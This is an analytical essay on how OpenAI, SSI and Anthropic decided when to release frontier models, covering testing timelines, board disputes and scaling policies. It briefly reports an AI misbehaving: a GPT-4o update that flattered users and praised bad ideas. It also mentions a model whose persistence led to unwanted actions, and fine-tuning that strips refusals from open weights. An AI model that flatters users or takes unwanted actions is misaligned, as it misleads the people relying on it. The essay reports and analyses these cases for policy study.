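OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience showed that real use can reveal faults that tests miss, but the users were OpenAI's own staff, so the company learned this without releasing the model to the public. The failures were new, and OpenAI linked them to the model's persistence, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. This supports the critics' view that stronger models can fail in ways that weaker ones do not.

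### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, supposedly to improve its personality. The chatbot began to flatter people absurdly, and users posted examples of it praising plainly bad ideas. OpenAI restored the previous version within days. ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War* discusses the episode.

OpenAI later explained why it missed the problem. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the other results. It also began using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training, and people often approve of replies that agree with them.

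Supporters of early release can fairly say that the system worked. Ordinary users found the fault almost at once, and OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it ran the model on its own servers. The update was also a small change to an existing product, which is where Trager expects the method to work best.

Opponents can reply that expert testers had sensed something wrong before the launch and that OpenAI went ahead anyway. User feedback had also helped cause the model's flattery, and a trial with a few users failed to expose the problem because they enjoyed being flattered. So developers can't rely on users to report faults that are subtle or pleasant. If the update had made GPT-4o only a little more flattering, it might have stayed in place for months.

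### What people learn by using AI

Altman wanted people, policymakers and institutions to "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of AI while there was still time to adapt the economy and pass laws. Scott Alexander restates this part of the argument in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that both the technical problem of controlling AI and political problems such as unemployment are easier to work on when change is gradual and there are concrete systems to think about.

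Descriptions and demonstrations are often unconvincing, as OpenAI found when some researchers dismissed its warnings about GPT-2 as publicity. People who had used the full model would have been better able to judge the warnings for themselves.

But using a model mostly teaches people about that model. Someone who has spent two years correcting a chatbot's mistakes may conclude that AI is clumsy and not very dangerous. Mowshowitz argues that under exponential growth, where each increase is larger than the last, a society that waits to see harm before taking precautions will "inevitably respond too late". Gradual release gives people a chance to prepare, but it can also make them complacent. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether developers also tell the public what they expect from their next models.

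Some of the same learning is possible without a public launch. A company could let legislators, teachers and security officials try a model under supervision. This would reach far fewer people, and the company would choose them.

### Overhang

The overhang argument has two versions, one about computing power and one about finished models. Altman gave the first in 2023. He and many of his colleagues thought AGI would be safest if it came soon rather than far in the future, and if takeoff, the climb from the first AGI to much more powerful systems, was slow rather than fast.

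They reasoned that chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year, whether or not anyone builds AGI. If AGI comes late, its developers will have enough hardware to run huge numbers of copies at once, or to quickly train a much larger version. Developers who build it early will have to wait for more chips, which will give safety researchers time to study the system and fix its faults.

However, the supply of chips also depends on the demand for AI, and the surge in spending after ChatGPT helped to pay for more of them. The reader on the Alignment Forum also questioned Altman's suggestion that shorter timelines might make it easier for developers to coordinate. The reader was willing to believe this if the developers were seriously trying, but OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, which in the reader's view brought AGI closer "while also making coordination worse". The reader suspected that Altman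 was justifying something he wanted to do anyway.

The overhang argument is more convincing when it is about finished models, as it was when Dario Amodei called the withheld Claude an overhang. If a company keeps training stronger models but stops releasing them, the public gets several steps of progress at once when one is released or leaks.

A company can also avoid such a jump by training more slowly. The overhang argument is therefore a good reason to prefer public progress to secret progress, but not to prefer fast progress to slow. Supporters of OpenAI's approach can answer that a single company has little power to slow the field, so it has to choose between releasing models and building them in private. This is reasonable if rivals will continue at full speed.

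### How each release pays for the next

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the launch of ChatGPT had been a "Rorschach test" for people who work on AI. Those who expected continuous progress saw the launch as an opportunity to learn, while those who expected a sudden leap saw it as a setback for safety.

Mowshowitz rejects this explanation. He thinks ChatGPT mattered mainly because it was a "starting gun" for much heavier use of AI and spending on it, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. Someone who expects perfectly smooth progress can still object to all of these effects. He adds that competitors can learn from a released model by copying its outputs, and that releasing every model as soon as it is ready encourages other companies to do the same.

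Revenue from releases also weakens the case for small steps. A company whose income has grown tenfold can afford a much larger training run, so a successful release makes a big jump to the next model more likely. If a release is meant to give people time to adapt, the company would have to spend the proceeds slowly, which investors rarely ask for.

Altman answered in 2023 that safety and capability often advance together. He wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase, but he gave no way to measure it. Computing power is one rough indicator. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Nolan reports that about six people familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that the company never kept the promise.

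In his essay, Altman also cited OpenAI's structure as a safeguard. The cap on investors' returns was supposed to reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophic for profit, and the nonprofit could override commercial interests. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, though the nonprofit kept a supervisory role.

### Knowing when to stop

In March 2025 Mowshowitz agreed that making models available was helpful on the whole, provided that developers took proper precautions and used iterative deployment "in part to figure out when to stop". He thought developers could responsibly move faster with closed models than with open ones, because closed models leave them more options if something goes wrong.

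In both documents OpenAI accepted that such a point might come, but it did not say how anyone would recognise it. The capability levels in the *Preparedness Framework* are more specific, but they cover severe dangers from the model itself, not the race that Altman had worried about in 2023. A release could pass every test in the framework and still lead competitors to shorten their own testing.

OpenAI continued to defend iterative deployment. In January 2026 Ziad Reslan, from its product policy staff, explained the reasons for it on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Reslan, 2026) and took questions about whether it had always worked as intended.

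### Sutskever's opposite plan

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later, he and two co-founders announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company that would release nothing until it had built superintelligence. SSI described itself as a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product". Sutskever told Bloomberg that safe superintelligence would be the company's first product and that it would "not do anything else up until then", according to GZERO Media's *What is safe superintelligence*. He meant "safe" as nuclear engineers use the word, in contrast to "trust and safety", the internet industry's term for moderating content.

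SSI's founders argued that a company with no products could protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. They still planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. At OpenAI in 2020, Amodei had similarly wanted to build large models quickly and release them slowly, but SSI went further by planning no intermediate releases. If it succeeded, the public would go straight from other companies' models to a superintelligence, the kind of jump OpenAI hoped to avoid.

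Hetzner (2024) pointed out that it was not clear how SSI would pay its bills, but the company had raised $3 billion from investors by November 2025. Sutskever told Patel that this money went further than it seemed, because rivals spend much of theirs on running models for customers and on engineers and salespeople. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said that OpenAI had to divide its computing power among many more projects. When Patel asked how SSI would eventually make money, Sutskever said the answer would "reveal itself".

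Sutskever's company, SSI, has raised billions without selling anything, which weakens the claim that a lab must release products to survive. But few founders have his reputation, and his investors will presumably want a return eventually.

### Sutskever changes his mind

In the same interview Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," Sutskever replied. He saw a lot of merit in staying out of what he called the "rat race", since competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change, both because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where it could affect people's lives.

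Sutskever said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance". He said that people, including most who work on AI, find it very hard to imagine systems that don't yet exist. He compared this to talking about old age with someone young, who can try to picture it but soon returns to the present. He argued that reading an essay about what AI will do is far less persuasive than seeing an AI do it, so developers have to show people the real thing. He predicted that governments and the public would then want to act, that fierce competitors would begin working together on safety, and that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" once their systems felt powerful to them.

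Sutskever's new position was closer to OpenAI's, but it rested on only part of its argument. He wanted people to see powerful AI so that they would take it seriously. Patel, not Sutskever, argued that real use makes a technology safer by exposing its faults. Sutskever answered that even a straight-shot plan would involve gradual release, and that the plans differed over what a company should release first. He imagined a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old, eager but ignorant, that would learn each job by doing it. On this view, much trial and error would still happen after release, but with a far more capable system than the early chatbots.

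Sutskever had reason to defend his own company's plan, so his doubts about it deserve some weight. However, he said only that his change of mind might affect what SSI did. His reason for changing his mind would also support public demonstrations that stop short of a product, which would show people what AI could do without drawing SSI so far into the competition he wanted to avoid.

In July 2026, SSI gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion and might soon reveal a product. If SSI releases a language model that falls short of superintelligence, it will have abandoned the plan it announced in 2024.

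## Launch dates against testing time at OpenAI, 2023–2025

By autumn 2023, OpenAI was selling chatbots to millions of people, and few of its staff still expected it to keep a finished model private for long. Staff argued instead about who had to check a model before launch and how much time the launch date left for checking. The dispute reached the board, where it became mixed up with a quarrel about Sam Altman's honesty.

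### Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023 Helen Toner, one of OpenAI's outside directors, published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University think tank where Toner worked, released the paper. *Decoding Intentions* is about costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer if they back down or fail to deliver. Most of the paper concerns governments, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release language models.

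*Decoding Intentions* praised Anthropic for holding back Claude until another company had released something similar. The paper said the delay showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. It gave OpenAI some credit for publishing GPT-4's system card, but said the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. The delay is an odd example of a signal, though, because rivals could not tell in 2022 that Anthropic was holding Claude back.

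Altman told Toner that she had harmed the company. He wrote to colleagues that the paper was dangerous at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended it as academic work, though she told the board she wished she had phrased some of it better. Altman had a point, since few companies would welcome a director who publicly praised a competitor's caution. But OpenAI's directors answered to a nonprofit mission, and their job included judging whether its launches were responsible.

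Altman then tried to get Toner off the board. In Keach Hagey's account, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #12*, Altman told one director, Ilya Sutskever, that another, Tasha McCauley, had said Toner should leave, but McCauley had not said this. According to The Decoder, Altman described his approach as "ham-fisted" but not manipulative.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer documents, on 6 November 2023. Before the release, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, needed to know whether the model had to go through the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Altman told her the legal department had said it did not.

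Murati described the exchange under oath in a video deposition shown in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She sent the model through the board anyway, to be safe.

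Murati does not name the model in reports of her testimony, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that the New Yorker identified it as GPT-4 Turbo. The story had already come out in 2025, when Windows Central relayed a Wall Street Journal report about a screenshot, apparently from Murati's Slack account, and a denial from Kwon, OpenAI's lead counsel. Most of this evidence therefore comes from Murati, who now runs a competing company. Kwon's denial supports her account, and the screenshot suggests she did not reconstruct the conversation years later.

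GPT-4 Turbo was largely a cheaper version of a model already on sale, and Mowshowitz thinks exempting it from review would not have been crazy. He objects to the claim about the lawyers. If a chief executive can waive a review by citing legal advice that nobody gave, the reviewers see only the models he wants them to see. The case shows a weak procedure rather than an unreviewed release, because Murati happened to check.

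### Altman's removal

On 16 November 2023 Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the other outside director, signed a document dismissing Altman. They announced the next day that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned in less than five days. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

Toner said the board fired Altman, the chief executive, over a long pattern of dishonesty and not because a technical advance had frightened it, Fortune reported. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, found that the firing did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development" or the company's finances, according to OpenAI. Many outsiders had assumed that cautious directors were trying to stop Altman from releasing AI too fast. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors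 had been free to fire him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", Fortune (2024) reported.

A weakness of WilmerHale's review is that OpenAI published only a summary. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #16*, found that many current and former employees were shocked by how little the company disclosed. But the review's finding about the pace of development is probably right, because Toner agrees with it despite having every reason to dispute the review.

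The complaints against Altman still had a good deal to do with releases. Most of those below come from Hagey's account.

| Complaint | Connection with releasing models |
|---|---|
| He did not tell the outside directors about ChatGPT before it launched | Direct |
| He said the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved one | Direct |
| He did not tell directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval | Direct |
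| He misreported the lawyers' view on reviewing GPT-4 Turbo | Direct |
| He misreported McCauley's view of Toner | Indirect, because the quarrel began with a paper on release policy |
| He did not disclose that he owned OpenAI's startup fund | None |
| He promised both Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, control of research | None |

The complaints in the direct group are about what Altman told people, and only the Indian test involved a release that had gone ahead without a required safety review. McCauley learned of that test when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach", and directors can't supervise releases they hear about only by chance. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in the Economist that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety rules. The new directors replied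 by citing WilmerHale's finding, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). The two positions are compatible. The old board does not seem to have fired Altman to stop or delay any particular launch, but several of the falsehoods it accused him of concerned the checks meant to take place before a launch.

The failed dismissal also showed that the directors' main power, firing the chief executive, was far too drastic for a disagreement over a few weeks of testing. The board's safety committee gained the milder power to delay individual launches only in September 2024, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. The committee stayed under the nonprofit when OpenAI restructured, according to Delaware News (2025).

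### A week to test GPT-4o

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which committed staff to scoring new models for severe dangers before release. GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation with almost no delay, was the company's first big chance to apply the framework, according to a report in the Sun Journal. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

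Three people familiar with the work told the Washington Post that leaders had set GPT-4 Omni's May launch date and that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests for catastrophic risk. The team finished the tests in about a week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. A member of the preparedness team was milder, saying that the timing had been squeezed, this was "just not the best way to do it", and the company was rethinking its approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

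Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reported that OpenAI admitted the launch had been stressful for its safety team but insisted that it had not cut corners. In a statement that May, OpenAI said that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o and that staff had built tests around weaknesses in earlier versions of the model. So the single week covered the framework's own tests, and other safety work had started well before it.

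The employees who complained mostly expected GPT-4o to pass the tests, but they were dismayed that the company treated them as an afterthought. The party invitations support their complaint, because anyone who found a serious problem that week would have had to persuade executives to cancel a launch they had already arranged to celebrate. The invitations don't show that the model was unsafe.

Under the framework, OpenAI could release GPT-4o if it scored no higher than "Medium" after safeguards. The scores OpenAI published in August were Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and Medium for persuasion, where the model's writing had slightly exceeded the lower threshold. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the first results had been based on incomplete data, and that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards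 allowed. The published persuasion score was within the release limit, so the two accounts conflict on whether the rushed tests produced the right result.

### The 2024 resignations

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned within days of the GPT-4o launch and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, so his statement is only weak evidence about the week of testing.

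Leike's dispute with the company was largely about the computing power it had promised his team. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it got 1% to 2% of the company's total, not the promised 20%, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the promise had never been realistic. Researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

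William Saunders, another member of the team, had left in February 2024. He later compared OpenAI to the company that built the Titanic, and said he would rather have worked on something like the Apollo programme, which took risks but prepared carefully for failures. In September he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had pioneered some tests for dangerous abilities but had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour, and that he feared the company would miss a dangerous ability in a future model. His criticism is more specific than Leike's about how a launch date can make tests less reliable, although he left before GPT-4o's launch and could not say first-hand what happened then.

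In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public about risks. Some departing employees had been required to sign agreements not to criticise OpenAI or risk losing their shares. OpenAI dropped these terms in May, after they became public. People who resigned earlier may therefore have withheld some criticism.

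Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021, left in 2024 after the company disbanded her team, which was preparing for artificial general intelligence. She testified in Musk's case that OpenAI had been very research-focused when she arrived, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, the Piedmont Exedra reported, but her account of a research lab turning into a product company matches those of colleagues who left before the trial.

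### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. GPT-4 was tested for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, whereas some testers had less than a week with o3, a new reasoning model. The sources blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

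A person testing o3 called the cut in safety testing "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster", TechBriefly (2025) reported. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* also reported a tester's comment that stronger models called for more caution. The complaint is more serious because people who tested GPT-4 had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. The reply is partly fair, because GPT-4's six months included a lot of work to make the model useful, and testers in 2025 knew many of the faults to look for.

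Suppose, for illustration, that a team has a 10% chance of finding a particular fault in any week of testing. Its chance of having found the fault is 10% after one week and 94% after 26 weeks. If automation lets the team do ten weeks' work in one, its chance after one week rises to 65%, which is still much lower than after 26 weeks. Automation also helps mainly with faults that somebody has thought to write a test for. Two weeks after the Financial Times story, the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering passed its automated tests.

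The newspaper also reported that OpenAI sometimes ran safety tests on an earlier version of a model than the one it launched. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. The company had also committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models to see how much harm a determined user might do with them. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the public deserved to know if it was not doing so for its newest models.

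On 15 April 2025, four days after the report, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to say that it might adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, and would announce any adjustment. It would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The revision also removed persuasion, GPT-4o's highest-scoring category, from the dangers the framework tracks.

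The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard protects the public less once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's model will already explain how to make a weapon, OpenAI's refusal to do so adds little safety and may drive away customers who find its filters annoying. But a second unsafe model can still add to the danger, especially if it is easier to use or has many more users. The clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI's promise to remain stricter than the rival limits how far it can loosen its safeguards, but if the rival is very careless, OpenAI could keep that promise with safeguards that are still inadequate.

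### The open-weight model that OpenAI delayed twice

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice delayed a model whose weights it planned to publish. Altman had announced it in March as the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June he postponed it until later in the summer, saying that the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again, saying that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because it could not take the weights back once they were out.

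OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August. Before the release, staff ran the kind of test that Adler had asked about. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model to complete them by rewarding success and letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in "capture the flag" contests, where players break into a practice system to find hidden text.

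Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High level in both areas. It might have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already scored at or near the larger gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached High. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release it.

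This was a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, because anyone who downloads gpt-oss can train the refusals away. OpenAI also used its own training methods, which few attackers could match in 2025. However, the results were reassuring partly because gpt-oss scored below o3, the model whose short testing time had alarmed the Financial Times' sources. If the tests underestimated o3's capabilities, that comparison was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Attackers can also keep the weights for years and apply better methods as they become available.

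OpenAI had more reason to be patient with gpt-oss than with GPT-4o or o3. It could not recall the weights after release, and because it was giving the model away, three more weeks of testing cost it little revenue.

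## Anthropic's changing practice on frontier releases, 2023 to spring 2026

Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 partly because the public had no access to a model as strong. After ChatGPT came out, the company needed a new rule for deciding when to release a model. From September 2023, it based the decision on whether its safeguards were adequate, regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026, it made rivals' behaviour part of the decision again.

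### The case for building frontier models

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023, six days before it launched Claude. It wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field. Showing off a very strong model could have the same effect, so Anthropic had used the first Claude only for safety research until public models had nearly caught up.

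A company that follows this reasoning never releases first, but its rivals decide how long it waits. It could also release a dangerous model as soon as somebody else had released one.

Anthropic also had to explain why people worried about AI should build powerful models. It argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, including its own Constitutional AI, which trains a model to judge replies against written principles, work only on large models, it said, and researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow. It also argued that if large models are very dangerous, only people working with them can produce convincing evidence. In its view, using a competitor's model through an API would not be enough, because researchers need to retrain a model and examine its inner workings.

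All of these are reasons to build large models, not to sell them. The reason to release them is mostly money, as it was for OpenAI with GPT-3. Anthropic added that a safety-minded organisation should learn to put new research into real systems quickly, which is easier with users.

Anthropic acknowledged "a difficult trade-off". Its research might hasten the spread of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying weak models. It also considered the possibility that nobody can make very advanced AI safe. It said its job would then be to gather the evidence and warn others, and that it would assume this might be the case until it had good evidence otherwise. It named the failure of its own safety techniques as a key sign of this, but did not specify how badly they would have to fail before it stopped.

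### The race to the top

Dario Amodei's other argument for staying at the frontier is the "race to the top", in which rivals copy a careful company's practices. In his November 2026 essay, he adds that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes and detailed public accounts of risk can improve outside oversight. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

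Anthropic has some evidence for this effect beyond the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted. Some companies later added filters against bioweapon requests, Anthropic wrote in 2026, and California, New York and the European Union began to require safety frameworks from developers. But Anthropic's rivals had another reason to write these frameworks. The British government had also called for them, which Anthropic welcomed in *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

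Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field. He thinks leading is worth it because a leader has more influence, but adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

That footnote weakens the case for being first. A company that stayed slightly behind might get most of the benefit for its research and influence while causing less acceleration. It would probably lose customers, who tend to want the best model, but that is a commercial reason to lead.

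### The quarrel over Claude 3

Anthropic's first two public models were weaker than GPT-4. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 and advertised the largest version, Opus, as better than its peers on most common tests. Many people who follow AI safety were dismayed, because they thought Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier.

Nobody in the argument that followed produced a written promise, and the critics said they knew of no public statement ruling it out. In *Core views*, Anthropic had said only that it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Amodei had said that the company shouldn't race ahead or build far bigger models than others, but that it needed models reasonably close to the state of the art for its safety work. This implies staying level with the leaders or a little behind them, but he did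 not promise to do so.

The stronger claims concern private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic in 2021, reportedly believed it had a policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, said he came away from a long talk with Amodei in October 2022 thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but sell only its second-best, and would catch up only after another company moved first. A critic of the company later reported that another early investor and some job candidates had understood much the same.

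Employees had different memories of whether Anthropic had promised not to advance the state of the art. One researcher had studied the company's strategy before joining and never got that impression. He had understood only that Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models. A critic replied that another employee remembered the promise as widespread in 2022, and privately sent him the quotation. The researcher read it and said it did not mean what the critic claimed.

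Anthropic's defenders think hopeful listeners mistook a description of strategy for a promise. They add that Claude 3 barely broke the supposed promise, since it came out a year after GPT-4, was only slightly better, and still lost to a newer version of GPT-4 on some tests. One commenter thought no company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment could keep such a promise for long, so nobody should have believed it.

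The critics answer that Anthropic gained money, recruits and goodwill from people who believed it, and that the company did not correct them. They also point to a leaked 2023 investor presentation, in which Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Branwen noted that a company could train the best model without selling it, so the presentation did not strictly contradict what he had heard. But few investors would invest billions of dollars in a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor.

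Amodei probably did describe a policy of following others, because Branwen and Moskovitz remembered similar things and Anthropic's releases fitted the policy until 2024. It is impossible to tell from their recollections whether he presented it as binding. The launch of ChatGPT could have justified changing the policy, since the race Anthropic wanted to avoid had begun. The company would have avoided much of the quarrel by announcing the change.

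### A rule based on safeguards

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to address the risk of catastrophes causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2 was at level 2, which covered models with early signs of dangerous knowledge that was too unreliable to be much use. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own.

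Before training a level 3 model, the company had to have security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the model's weights. Before deploying one, it had to have leading experts attack the system, and the experts had to fail to get seriously dangerous help from it. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training or delay the release.

A company could train a model past a danger level between tests, so Anthropic built in a margin. It would test a model each time its effective computing power had grown fourfold, and it designed the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the computing power at which it expected real danger. For example, if danger begins at 600 units, the tests trigger at 100. A model that narrowly passes at 99 units will have reached 396 by the next test, well short of 600.

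If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote to this version, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The policy was stricter than Anthropic's reasoning about the first Claude, which it had considered acceptable to release because a rival had already launched. But the policy did not address acceleration risk. Anthropic could immediately release a model with excellent safeguards that was far ahead of everyone else's, even if that set off a rush among competitors. Some people who had expected the company to stay behind the frontier did not notice that the new policy allowed it to lead.

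The stricter safeguards first took effect in May 2025, with the launch of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer show that the model would not help novices make biological weapons, so it added filters that check both requests and replies. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, gives a personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He believes the company would not have made these filters so hard to evade without the policy, because many departments had to cooperate and a written requirement settled arguments about priorities.

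Anthropic had also relaxed one requirement on 14 May, eight days before that launch. Its level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, whereas the previous exemption covered only some who worked for foreign states. The company said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from the few employees able to steal a model. That is plausible, but a rule does little to constrain a launch if the company can change it a week before it applies.

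### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now mostly recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them unilaterally. This changed what Anthropic would do when safeguards were not ready.

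| Situation | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals press ahead without strong safeguards | Pause or delay | No promise to pause; publish the risks and the reasons for continuing |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Pause or delay | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Pause or delay | Delay until its own overall protection is at least as good |
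| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | No specific promise | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The two remaining promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. They also require clear evidence about models that competitors may be keeping secret. Since leading developers are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic may seldom be sure that it has a large lead. Karnofsky himself thinks these promises do little more than signal intentions.

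Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. The tests had not produced the clear warnings the company had hoped for. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory study had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had done little to require stronger safeguards, and one company might be unable to meet the highest standards. The research organisation RAND had found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

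These rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote that if a careful developer stops and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told Time that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In terms of the collective action problem described by Askell and colleagues, Anthropic had promised to cooperate whatever its rivals did, and now promised to cooperate only when they cooperated or when it was safely ahead.

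Karnofsky adds that the old rule was making Anthropic's judgment worse. Its leaders thought models might well reach the next danger levels within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff who expected such a pause would be tempted to conclude that a model was below the next danger level. He wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", and thinks pausing alone in 2026 would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its rivals raise money and recruit.

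People who replied to Karnofsky were angrier about the broken promise than about the reasoning. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, often when he complained about Claude 3, and had contrasted it with the vague assurances about the frontier. Others said people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal, and that a voluntary pause had never been its main purpose. But he wished the first version had not so strongly suggested a unilateral commitment.

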